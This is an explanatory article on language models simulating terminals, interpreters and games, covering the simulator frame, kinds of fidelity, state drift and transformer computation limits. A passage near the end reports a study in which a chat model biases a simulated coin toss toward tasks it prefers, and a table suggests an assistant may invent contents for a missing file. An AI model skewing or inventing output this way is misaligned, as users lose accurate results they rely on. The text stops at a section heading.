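# Language models as simulators of computers, game worlds and other processes that are not characters

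## What it means for a language model to simulate a process

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people know language models as chatbots, which write one side of a conversation. But they can also continue text in which a person interacts with a computer or a game. In a terminal log, a user types a command and the machine prints a result. In a text adventure, a player types "open the door" and the game describes the next room. Given the start of either kind of text, a language model can write the next result itself, although no machine runs the command and no game keeps track of the doors. The model is then simulating a process rather than a character.

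Some researchers create such simulations deliberately. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in place of software that the researchers cannot copy or run, so that AI agents (language models that take actions, such as typing commands) can train and be tested on it. Other people encounter simulations by accident, when a chatbot prints the result of a program that never ran. In both cases, it matters whether the output matches what the real process would have produced, and where its details came from.

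### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. From a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the model computes a probability for each token that could come next:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)$$

A separate step, sampling, picks one token according to those probabilities, usually using a random number. The program appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again on the result. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call this loop autoregressive sampling. The loop makes the model's output part of its input, and it has no step for removing or changing a token already chosen. Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and text outside the window has no effect on the next token.

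A base model is a network trained on a large body of text only to predict the next token. Developers usually train it further to answer as an assistant, which makes it a chat model. The difference matters here mainly for how a simulation starts. To simulate a terminal with a base model, a user supplies the opening lines of a terminal log, which the model will tend to continue in the same vein. With a chat model, the user gives an instruction instead, like the prompt from ChatGPT's early days that told it to act as a Linux terminal and leave out all explanations.

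### Simulator and simulacrum

To avoid confusing the model with what its text depicts, Shanahan and colleagues use two terms from the pseudonymous writer janus. The simulator is the trained model running in its sampling loop, and it can continue any text. A simulacrum is the person, thing or process that a text depicts, and it lasts only as long as the text depicts it. One simulator can produce any number of simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues focus mostly on characters, but a simulated Linux terminal is a simulacrum in the same sense.

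Distinguishing a language model from the process it simulates helps in interpreting errors. When a simulated terminal prints a wrong sum, the error should be attributed primarily to the simulated terminal under that prompt, because the same model may get the sum right when prompted to write a worked solution in a maths textbook.

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) adds a referent and an observer. The referent is the process that the simulation is meant to resemble, and it may be real or abstract. The observer is whoever reads the model's output as a state of that referent. Simmons treats simulation as relative to the observer, so one system can simulate another for one person but not for someone else. Whether some outputs count as errors therefore depends on the observer.

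### State, transition and observation

The state of a process is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. An action, such as a typed command, brings about a transition to a new state, and the process then shows an observation, which is usually a small part of that state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) sets the two steps out separately. From the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$,

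$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

$\mathcal{T}$ stands for the rules of change, $\Omega$ stands for the rules of display, and $\sim$ means that either may involve chance. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) define these parts for a terminal in *HalluWorld*. Its state is the filesystem and the running processes, its rules are those of the Bash command language, and its printed output gives only a partial view of the files.

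A language model has no access to $s_t$. It has text. So it computes something else:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $c$ is the setup text, $\theta$ is the model's trained parameters, and the hat marks a prediction. The model predicts the next observation from the setup, the past actions and observations, and the current action. A model used or trained to do this is a language world model. Long and colleagues define the term by a formula of this form, as does *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026).

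That formula does not include state, which causes problems. In an example from Long and colleagues, a user deletes `report.txt` and the terminal prints nothing. Many turns later, the user types `cat report.txt`, the command that displays the file, and the correct output is an error message. A simulator can get this right only if it infers from the deletion command that the file is gone and applies that change in later turns. Writing the whole state into the prompt would help, but *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* points out that the state of a realistic system may be too large for that. Some changes are also indirect results of an action. In an example from *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024), a player turns on a sink, and the cup in it fills with water because the tap is running.

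Simulating a terminal, or the interpreter of a programming language such as Python, is the strictest case, because many commands have exactly one right output. A text adventure is looser, because many wordings can describe the same room. A typical prompt in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives the model the task, the history, the current observation and the latest action in a science-themed game, and asks for the next observation. Here too, the state includes more than the text describes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, mention the contents of a closed drawer, which no description has listed but which matter once someone opens it.

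A search engine takes a query and returns titles and snippets. The Qwen Team classes it as stateless because nothing carries over from one search to the next except through the conversation, but nearly everything in the results depends on what the web actually contains. The last case is a document with fixed conventions, such as a server log or a league table. It receives no commands, so each new line counts as a step, and the conventions (times ascend, columns add up) serve as the rules.

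### A terminal session, line by line

Suppose the setup text describes a Linux terminal whose user is in the home directory, and nothing more. The user types six commands.

| Command | Simulated output | What fixes the output | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | `Documents notes.txt projects` | nothing yet | free |
| `echo 7 > a.txt` | (none) | the rules of the shell | computable |
| `cat a.txt` | `7` | the transcript | recorded |
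| `python3 -c "print(17*23)"` | `391` | a rule that the model must work out | computable |
| `date` | `Tue Mar 12 14:05:31 UTC 2024` | the world outside the transcript | external |
| `ls` | `Documents a.txt notes.txt projects` | the transcript, including the first listing | recorded |

The command `ls` lists the files in a directory. If the prompt for a simulated terminal mentions no files, countless listings would fit it equally well, and sampling again would probably produce a different one. Shanahan and colleagues observe the same thing in the game of twenty questions. If you ask a chatbot to reveal the object it has supposedly been thinking of, then regenerate the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers just as well.

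Once the first listing is in the transcript, later output has to be consistent with it. The second `ls` has to show both `notes.txt`, which was sampled by chance, and `a.txt`, which the user created on purpose. If the user typed `cat notes.txt`, a "No such file" message would be a mistake, but the text inside the file would still be undetermined until it appeared. Whether the second listing puts `a.txt` before or after `Documents` depends on the machine's language settings, which nothing has specified, but later listings have to keep whichever order the model produces.

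The model can print the 7 by copying it from the line above, but to print 391 it must calculate the product or recall it from training, because the number appears nowhere in the transcript and no Python interpreter is running. Liu and colleagues measured a similar gap in *HalluWorld*, although their benchmark tests models with questions about a world rather than having them simulate it. In a grid-based game, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what the current observation showed and 25.3% of questions about causes and the outcomes of actions.

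A model cannot work out the date by reasoning over the transcript. Without a clock, it can only print a plausible date, and what is plausible to it depends on when its training data was collected. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model, trained before the end of 2022, that still gives France as the football world champions. Printing such a value also constrains later output. If the user types `date` again, the second time must be later than the first.

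Which kind of content an output is depends on the setup and the observer. The Qwen Team's sample prompt for a terminal simulator lists the operating system, the Python version (3.10.12), the memory and the disk size, which turns much of the free content into recorded content. The output of the first `ls` is free if the user is playing with an imaginary machine, but if they take it as a report on their own laptop, there is a true answer on a real disk and an invented listing is wrong.

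### Three kinds of fidelity

Surface fidelity is how closely the simulated output resembles the real process's output. Transition fidelity is how often the simulated next state or output is the one the real process would give. If the Python command had printed 381, the output would still have had surface fidelity, because it would have been a bare integer on its own line, but it would have lowered transition fidelity, because the real command would print a different number.

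Li and colleagues test single steps by giving the model a real transcript up to some action and checking whether its prediction exactly matches the real result. They note that exact matching undercounts correct predictions in a game where different sentences can describe the same state. Predicting a single step is easier than simulating many steps in a row (a rollout), where the model builds on its own earlier output instead of a real transcript. To test rollouts, they let an agent play inside the simulation, replay its actions in the real game, and check whether it still succeeds.

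Processes that involve chance need a different measure. Suppose the user had asked for the roll of a die. Any whole number from 1 to 6 is acceptable, so no single output can expose a bad simulation. Distributional fidelity is how closely the frequencies of simulated outcomes match those of the real process. Simmons gives a formal condition for a coin toss, which in simplified notation is

$$d\big(P_{\text{coin}},\ \tau(P_{\text{model}})\big) < \varepsilon$$

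The function $\tau$ translates the model's tokens into outcomes ("Heads" into heads), $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the observer will accept. How closely the model simulates a process also depends on how its tokens are sampled. In one of Simmons's examples, the model assigns 0.51 to "Heads" and 0.49 to "Tails". Sampling randomly from these probabilities simulates a nearly fair coin, while always choosing the most likely token produces heads every time.

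Successive tosses of a real coin are independent, so a simulation should reproduce that independence as well as the frequencies of heads and tails. In 2023 Jan K sampled sequences of coin flips from ada, an early OpenAI model, and found them neither fair nor independent. After four or five identical results in a row, the model had a high probability of continuing to repeat that result. This can happen because each simulated toss becomes part of the model's input and can influence later tosses.

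High surface fidelity does not guarantee high fidelity on the other two measures, and surface fidelity is the only one of the three that a reader can judge at a glance. Researchers therefore have to assess fidelity separately for each measure and each process, and for rollouts as well as single steps.

### Hallucinated state and state drift

The output of the first `ls` implies a disk with three entries, but no such disk exists. Hallucinated state, in the broad sense, is any state that the output implies but no real system holds. The term covers harmless invention as well as error, and a simulated terminal requires such state to work.

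*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell the two apart. An evaluator must first specify a reference world (the states and rules that count as true), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and in the paper's narrower usage only a false claim is a hallucination. On an imaginary machine, the existence of `notes.txt` starts out as unknown, and inventing it does no harm. Hallucinated state becomes an error in three ways: leaving the file out of the second listing contradicts the transcript, printing 381 contradicts the rules of arithmetic, and reporting the file on a laptop that doesn't have it contradicts a real system.

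The Qwen Team's sample prompt shows why a simulation needs a policy for resolving conflicts in its prompt. The description of the machine lists 41 GB of free disk space, but a later instruction specifies only 2 GB. Without a rule for which takes precedence, nobody can say whether a simulated report of 41 GB is false.

State drift is the loss or alteration of earlier state during a rollout. In the session, it would show up as a second listing without `a.txt`, or with `todo.txt` where `notes.txt` used to be. Drift may occur in a long session because the first listing has fallen out of the context window. It can also occur with the whole transcript in view, particularly when a command changed the state and no output showed the change. To counter drift, Long and colleagues keep an explicit record of the state beside the transcript, in which a missing entry means "unknown" rather than "absent".

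An invented detail, such as the file name `notes.txt`, might be an arbitrary draw at the moment of writing, or the model's internal computation might have fixed it earlier. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires specially designed tests.

### How many processes one model can simulate

The Qwen Team trained models that each simulate seven kinds of environment in text: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web pages and desktop operating systems. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) gives a general reason to expect one model to simulate so many things. It argues that large language models model text, not language, and that predicting a text as well as possible would involve simulating whatever produced it, including physical and fictional worlds as well as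 the author's mind.

How closely any actual model approaches that ideal has to be tested, and the results need careful interpretation. According to the same work, the claim that "large language models cannot" do something only ever means that nobody has yet found a simulacrum that can. For example, a model that fails to simulate a terminal under one prompt may succeed under another. When a model does produce a convincing transcript, this shows only that the output looks right, and the transitions between states still have to be checked.

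## Arguments that text prediction covers more than people

*Simulators*, an essay that janus published on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, makes the fullest case that predicting a text means simulating whatever produced it. The essay concerns base models and grew out of long sessions with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Janus objected to two common views of such a model, as an agent that pursues a goal and as an oracle that tries to give true answers. Neither view explains why the same model will continue a villain's speech, a mistaken forum post or a configuration file, depending only on the text it gets. The essay's alternative starts from how training scores a prediction.

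### What log loss rewards

During training, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a real text. Its penalty, the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write $q(w \mid c)$ for the frequency with which token $w$ really follows context $c$, and $p(w \mid c)$ for the model's probability. The average penalty in that context is

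$$-\sum_w q(w \mid c)\,\log p(w \mid c) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the uncertainty that remains even when the true frequencies are known, so no model can reduce it. The other term measures the mismatch between $q$ and $p$ and is zero only when the two are equal, so a model minimises its average loss by matching the true frequencies. If one kind of request in a server log leads to `OK` 70% of the time and `ERROR` 30% of the time, a model that predicts 70/30 has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that predicts 90/10 has a loss of 0.76, although both give `OK` the higher probability.

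The formula does not depend on whether a person wrote the text. Janus then points out that much text does not record anybody's goal-directed action. The essay's example is the year in a timestamp, which is a fact about the world that nobody chose, even if somebody chose to save the file. To lower its loss on tokens like this one, a model has to learn the regularities behind them, which come from calendars, machines and physical events. A model that captured only people would keep predicting timestamps and error messages poorly. A predictor can also improve without predicting more intelligent things, for example by predicting the weather more accurately.

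I think this argument is right about what training rewards, but it is much weaker evidence of what a given network has learned. A model can often get the year right by copying it from an earlier line, without any grasp of calendars. Janus also makes the conclusion conditional, describing GPT as a simulator insofar as training has produced a network that does what the loss rewards. The training that the essay describes also scores each token against real text, and the model never has to continue its own output. The loss therefore doesn't directly penalise state drift, which is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a long terminal session.

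### Physics and the Game of Life

To explain how one model can produce both people and processes, janus compares the model to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. The trained model corresponds to the rules, and a simulated terminal to a glider. The same rules apply to every starting pattern, including new ones, and few patterns behave like agents.

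The comparison with physics also explains why a wrong answer should be attributed to the simulated terminal and not to the model. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student and not to the laws of physics, although the student's brain obeys those laws. Physicists also infer laws from the events they observe, and can then calculate what would happen in situations they have never seen. Janus expects a good text predictor to generalise in the same way, so that a prompt describing a machine that appears in no training document can still produce a sensible session.

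A terminal log, however, shows only part of a computer's state, whereas a Game of Life grid is the complete state of the game. In a table comparing several kinds of simulator, Janus acknowledges that GPT treats its input as partial evidence for an uncertain prediction, while the Game of Life applies its rules mechanically. The "physics" that a language model learns are therefore regularities in how text continues, which need not resemble how the machine described in the text works.

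Readers have argued ever since about what the essay means. One critic in the comments thought it meant that the network steps an internal copy of the world forward in time, and found that implausible. Defenders replied that the text itself is the state of the simulation, that adding a token is one step, and that the essay claims almost nothing about how the network chooses the token. One of them compared this to weather forecasting. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how they interact. GraphCast, a machine-learning system from DeepMind, learns from past weather how the weather tends to develop, and skips the detailed calculation. On this reading, a language model simulates a Linux machine in the way that GraphCast simulates the atmosphere.

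### Details that appear only when needed

Janus describes learned simulations as partially observed and "lazily rendered", a term from computer graphics for drawing things only when they come into view. For example, the model did not generate the contents of `notes.txt` in the earlier terminal session because the file was never opened. Simulating this way takes much less computation, because the model never has to represent a whole disk. Janus compares it to human imagination, which also leaves most of a scene blank.

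This works well as long as nothing visible depends on the missing details, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose a user of the imaginary machine types `sha256sum notes.txt` before opening the file. The real command prints a hash, a string of 64 characters calculated from every byte of the file, and changing one byte gives a completely different string. A language model can easily print 64 plausible characters. But if the user then types `cat notes.txt`, the model has to produce text with that hash, and there is no known practical method for finding such a text. The text it prints won't match the hash, although only a reader who calculates the text's hash will find out.

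The essay raises two related difficulties and does not resolve them. The text in a training document usually omits much of what determined its continuation, so a computer that behaves quite deterministically may look random to a model given only the screen's contents. The best prediction is then a range of possible outputs, and sampling from it gives one machine that could have existed, which may not be the machine the user has in mind.

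The other difficulty is that several rules may fit the training text equally well but disagree elsewhere. If every example of a certain command in the training data comes from one version of Linux, a model could learn how the command works in general or only behavior specific to that version, and its training loss would be the same. The difference would show only when a prompt specified another version. Low training loss therefore cannot establish transition fidelity on unfamiliar machines, so researchers have to test it directly.

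### What it takes to predict a process

Predicting a process can be harder than running it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could choose the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the text from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Lists of hashes followed by the original texts are harder still, because the model has to work out each text from its hash.

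Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news reports of the day's events. The author of a results section only had to write down what the experiment showed, but a model that has read only the methods section must predict how the experiment turned out. The training task therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model matches the ability of the people who wrote the text. This extends janus's argument about timestamps, since the text depends on what happened in the laboratory as well as on the scientist.

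For a simulated terminal, the difficulty depends on the command. To print the product of 17 and 23, the model only needs to do the multiplication that Python would do. The Linux command `factor 391` prints `391: 17 23`, so the real machine has to factor the number, and a faithful simulation has to do the same. The primes on the web page are different, because their author had information that the reader doesn't yet have at that point in the text. Yudkowsky admits that GPT will not factor numbers of any significant size. A training objective can reward an answer that the model has no means of calculating, because the limits on calculation within a single step are separate from the objective.

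The essay concludes that GPTs are predictors and neither imitators nor simulators. Several reviewers objected in the comments that this goes further than the argument supports. The fact that the training task is prediction does not settle what the trained network does. People can also still use the network's predictions to run a simulation, so the argument does not refute that part of janus's account.

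Hubinger and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that prompting a model with a text gives it evidence that such a text exists, but doesn't make the contents true. A terminal log might come from a real session, a tutorial whose author tidied the output, or a novel about hackers. A model that predicts documents accurately should take all of these possibilities into account, so it could output something that no Linux machine would print and still be predicting the document well.

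### Accounts built around authors and characters

Other accounts of language models start with people. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting text sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, and that these inferences affect what it writes. To illustrate this, he trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 documents contained ten statements by a single author, whose type was not labeled.

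The network learned to keep its documents consistent. Of the documents it generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A linear classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it produced statements that fitted that kind of author 89% of the time.

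Andreas concedes in a footnote that real training data includes text from automated processes that have no intentions, but does not pursue the matter. Yet the experiment supports the wider view better than the paper's title suggests. Its "authors" were a short random procedure that drew statements from lists. The network inferred which procedure had produced a document, and it would have done the same if the lists had contained error messages from three makes of printer. The experiment does not cover processes that change as they run, such as a simulated computer whose files often change between commands, because each author's beliefs stay the same throughout a document.

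In their paper on role play, Shanahan and colleagues propose regenerating a chatbot's answer many times to tell different kinds of false statement apart. A chatbot that is making things up will give answers with widely differing meanings, while one whose training left it with a false belief, so to speak, will keep giving much the same answer. They do not mention terminals or file formats, but the same test is easy to apply to a simulated Python interpreter. An interpreter that wrongly prints 381 every time has a stable error, whereas one that prints a different wrong number each time is probably guessing. Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models and warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after further training.

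Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss that further training in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from its original training text. Some of these are nonhuman, such as the voice assistant Alexa. Later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users talk to. They say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's personality explains.

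Chat models sometimes produce text that no character speaks. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model, the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a conversation. The model treated the request as a line inside a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code and notes, and continued with the file's technical settings, including a Python version number. In another example, they sent Claude Opus 4.5 an ordinary chat message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets. It replied with a long stretch of Python code, apparently because programmers use that expression as a placeholder in scripts. These isolated examples show that assistant training does not remove a model's ability to continue a document with no Assistant in it, but they don't show whether the code would run.

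### A terminal, or an assistant playing a terminal

When someone asks a chatbot to act as a Linux terminal, the model may switch to continuing a terminal log, much as it continued the notebook file. Or it may still be predicting the words of the Assistant, a character who is now playing the part of a terminal. Marks and colleagues do not discuss this case. Their account of chat suggests that the Assistant is playing a part, but the notebook example suggests that the model could simulate a terminal directly.

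| Input | If the model continues a terminal log | If an assistant performs a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` | a bare list of files | the same list, perhaps with an explanation |
| `thanks` | a "command not found" error | perhaps a polite reply |
| `rm -rf ~` (delete the user's home directory) | no output | perhaps a warning or a refusal |
| `cat` with the name of a file that does not exist | an error message | perhaps some helpful invented contents |
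| a random choice between a pleasant and a harmful task | about the frequencies found in similar logs | perhaps a bias towards the pleasant task |

The early ChatGPT prompt told the model to leave out explanations. A terminal would not need that instruction, so whoever wrote it evidently expected an assistant to add them. But output without explanations does little to show whether the model is simulating a terminal directly or simulating an assistant that is playing one. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "faithful actor", a persona that plays another without letting its own goals interfere. An assistant that played a terminal this way would print exactly what a directly simulated terminal prints.

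Refusals are ambiguous as well, because they may not come from the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues also consider an "operating system view", in which the model is a neutral simulation engine and every goal belongs to a simulated persona. They allow that later training might add something like a content filter to that engine, which could block a dangerous line of terminal output even when the model isn't simulating the Assistant. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when given the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, even without chat formatting.

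Their coin-toss experiment gives better evidence that an assistant's traits can affect a process. The model continued text written from the user's side of a conversation, in which the user assigned one task to heads and another to tails. The text stopped just before the result of the toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as calculating a probability with dice, and to avoid the other, such as planning to poison a city's water. In the printed example, heads meant the dice task, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

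The bias appeared across 50 versions, which paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped the roles of heads and tails. The underlying base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The user was supposedly tossing the coin, so the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model generates. They also suggest that the model itself may instead have acquired the preferences, or that it may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

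The distinction between simulating a process directly and having the Assistant perform it is probably too sharp. A chat model can continue a file in which no Assistant appears, and it can also skew a coin toss that the Assistant has no part in. When a user asks for a terminal through the ordinary chat format, it seems safer to assume that the Assistant is performing one, because assistant training used that format. Researchers can test this by running the same commands through the chat model and its base model, then looking for errors that appear only in the chat model and serve an assistant's habits. For example, if only the chat model invents contents for a missing file, the Assistant is a more likely cause than poor knowledge of Linux.

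### Whether the simulator frame adds anything

In what sounds like a large concession, one of the essay's defenders wrote in its comments that the simulator frame is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. The defender saw the frame's benefit as expressing several ideas in a few words.

In the earlier log, a user deletes `report.txt` and later tries to display it. Described as a next-token predictor, a base model will give high probability to whatever usually follows such a log. To work out what that is, a person has to think about Linux, and will conclude that an error message comes next. Someone who already thinks of the model as simulating a Linux terminal can predict the error message directly. Another commenter's rule for using the simulator frame is to work out which real process most likely produced the text so far, and to expect the model to print what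 that process would produce next. The defender's remark is right, because someone who knew the training text well enough could make every such prediction without the word "simulator". But almost nobody knows the training text that well, while most people have some idea of what a terminal does.

The rule has obvious exceptions. It implies that a simulated computer will factor a large product of primes if a real one would, and the commenter who proposed the rule gives this as a case where it fails. Describing the model as a text predictor has the same problem, because correct factors are also more common than wrong ones in the text. Both descriptions need a separate account of what the network can calculate. Stressing next-token prediction can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that it confuses levels of description, and that at the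 level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a human is a next-sensation predictor.

A sceptic in the same discussion objected that, under this frame, almost any system that runs step by step could count as a simulator. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, also looks ahead through one position after another. The reply was that AlphaZero cannot take the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and continue in his style. It plays the moves it scores highest, regardless of who began the game. A language model that simulates a process should instead change its behaviour when the text implies a different process.

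The claim that a language model simulates a terminal can be tested. If the Python version in the setup text is changed from 3 to 2, the model's output for `print(7/2)` should change from `3.5` to `3`, because Python 2 rounds down when it divides whole numbers. A model that prints `3.5` in both cases has learned what Python output usually looks like, but is not simulating the machine described in the prompt.

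## Theorems on what a transformer can compute as it writes

How much a language model can calculate before it writes a token depends on the design of its network. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer calculates a list of numbers for every token, using the layer below's lists for that token and earlier ones. The top layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token.

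Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A model with 80 layers runs the same 80 whether it is about to print the product of 17 and 23 or the result of a loop that a Python interpreter would run a million times. Each extra token in a longer program adds another list of numbers, which makes the calculation wider but not deeper. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that depth can increase only when the model produces a token and then reads it back as input.

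### The bound on a single step

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers to circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input gets.
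- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The gates can count, in the sense that a gate can check whether at least $k$ of its inputs are on.

Roughly speaking, a problem is in TC0 if a very large team, all working at once, could solve it in a fixed number of rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that reads $n$ tokens and stores each number in about $\log n$ bits can only solve problems in TC0. A number with that much precision can identify any position in the text but can't hold the whole text. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers processing all the tokens in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train at huge scale.

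Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, which restricts them further. According to results collected in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), a fixed-precision transformer can track a process exactly over sequences of any length only if the process is r-trivial, meaning that it never returns to a state it has left. A light switch does not qualify, because it can be turned on and then off again.

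### Shuffling five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to need more depth is a long list of shuffles of five objects. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe it with balls that change places and with swaps in Python, and *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses a Python version as a benchmark. Here is a short run with five variables:

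| Line of code | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `a, c = c, a` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| `c, e = e, c` | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| `b, d = d, b` | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| `a, b = b, a` | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If the next line is `print(a)`, the correct output is 4. The order of the swaps matters, because the program would print 3 if the last swap were moved to the front.

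A light switch is much easier to track, because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Counting gates can compute this in a few rounds for a list of any length. Shuffles of up to four objects also reduce to a fixed number of counting problems, but nobody knows such a reduction for five. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in a larger class, NC1, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. A fixed-depth solution would therefore make TC0 and NC1 the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that transformers can't solve the shuffle problem in one step depends on a conjecture.

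The claim also concerns lists of arbitrary length, so it is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. A network can combine every pair of neighbouring shuffles into one shuffle at the same time, then pair up the results and repeat until one remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and twenty for about a million, so a model with dozens of layers might have enough depth for quite long lists. Programs in general are harder because nobody knows a comparable way to shorten an arbitrary computation.

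Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem concerns solving every case exactly, so it doesn't rule out a model that gets nearly all cases right. To address this, He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. They consider shuffles made of an even number of swaps, which allow 60 arrangements. Using a 2013 result by Miles and Viola, they put the ceiling for long lists at 1 in 60, the accuracy of random guessing. For transformers with $\log n$ bits of precision, this result must depend on the same conjecture, because an unconditional proof would settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

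Experiments with small transformers agree with the theory. Without written steps, the models were accurate only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

### Writing down each arrangement

To write each row of the table above, a person needs only the previous row and the next line of code, and so does a transformer that writes down each arrangement as it goes. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so one token can stand for each, and a fixed number of layers is enough to compute the next arrangement. With a longer list, the model writes more tokens, but no single step gets harder.

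Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved this for every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them:

$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, \sigma_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the state after step $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th input symbol and $\delta$ is the rule. In their construction, the transformer has just written $q_{i-1}$, so it can read the old state directly. It uses attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, to find $\sigma_i$. It then applies the rule and writes $q_i$. How much this helps depends on the number of steps the model may write before answering:

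| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about $\log n$ | at most the problems that need working memory of about $\log n$ |
| proportional to $n$ | every finite-automaton problem, including the shuffles |
| any fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design.

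Merrill and Sabharwal extend the construction to Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of rules. Each token the transformer writes records only the latest change, not the whole tape: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. The transformer works out what a cell contains by looking up the most recent token that records a write to that cell.

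A terminal log sometimes works the same way, as when the model could copy the contents of `a.txt` from the command that wrote them. But a user could also shuffle the contents of five files by renaming them with `mv`. Since `mv` normally prints nothing, the log would show which names changed but not which contents ended up where. After hundreds of such swaps, a model simulating the terminal would have to solve the shuffle problem at once to answer `cat a.txt`. If the user had displayed all five files after every swap, the log would contain each arrangement and the next answer would be easy.

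Written steps help only if their content advances the calculation. He and colleagues prove that replacing them with filler, or with a restatement of the question, lowers any transformer's accuracy to the task's ceiling. In their experiments, small models that wrote out the running result solved every list length tested, up to 128 shuffles, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Models trained to write fewer steps than there were shuffles did not solve the task. A simulated interpreter that prints a row of dots before its answer would therefore gain no useful depth.

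### Networks that are not standard transformers

State-space models such as Mamba update an internal state after every token, but a 2024 paper by Merrill and colleagues showed that the common versions are also confined to TC0. Older recurrent networks can compose shuffles with a single layer, and so could a modified state-space model that the paper proposes.

Newer designs can do more. *Complex KDA* (2026) proves that three layers of a modified recurrent design are enough to track shuffles of any fixed number of objects, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that the GDN design can track any process with finitely many states. Looped transformers instead run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can match deterministic written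 reasoning with as many repetitions as the reasoning has steps. The bound therefore depends on the design, and applying it to a product requires knowing what kind of network the product uses.

### Simulating a universal computer

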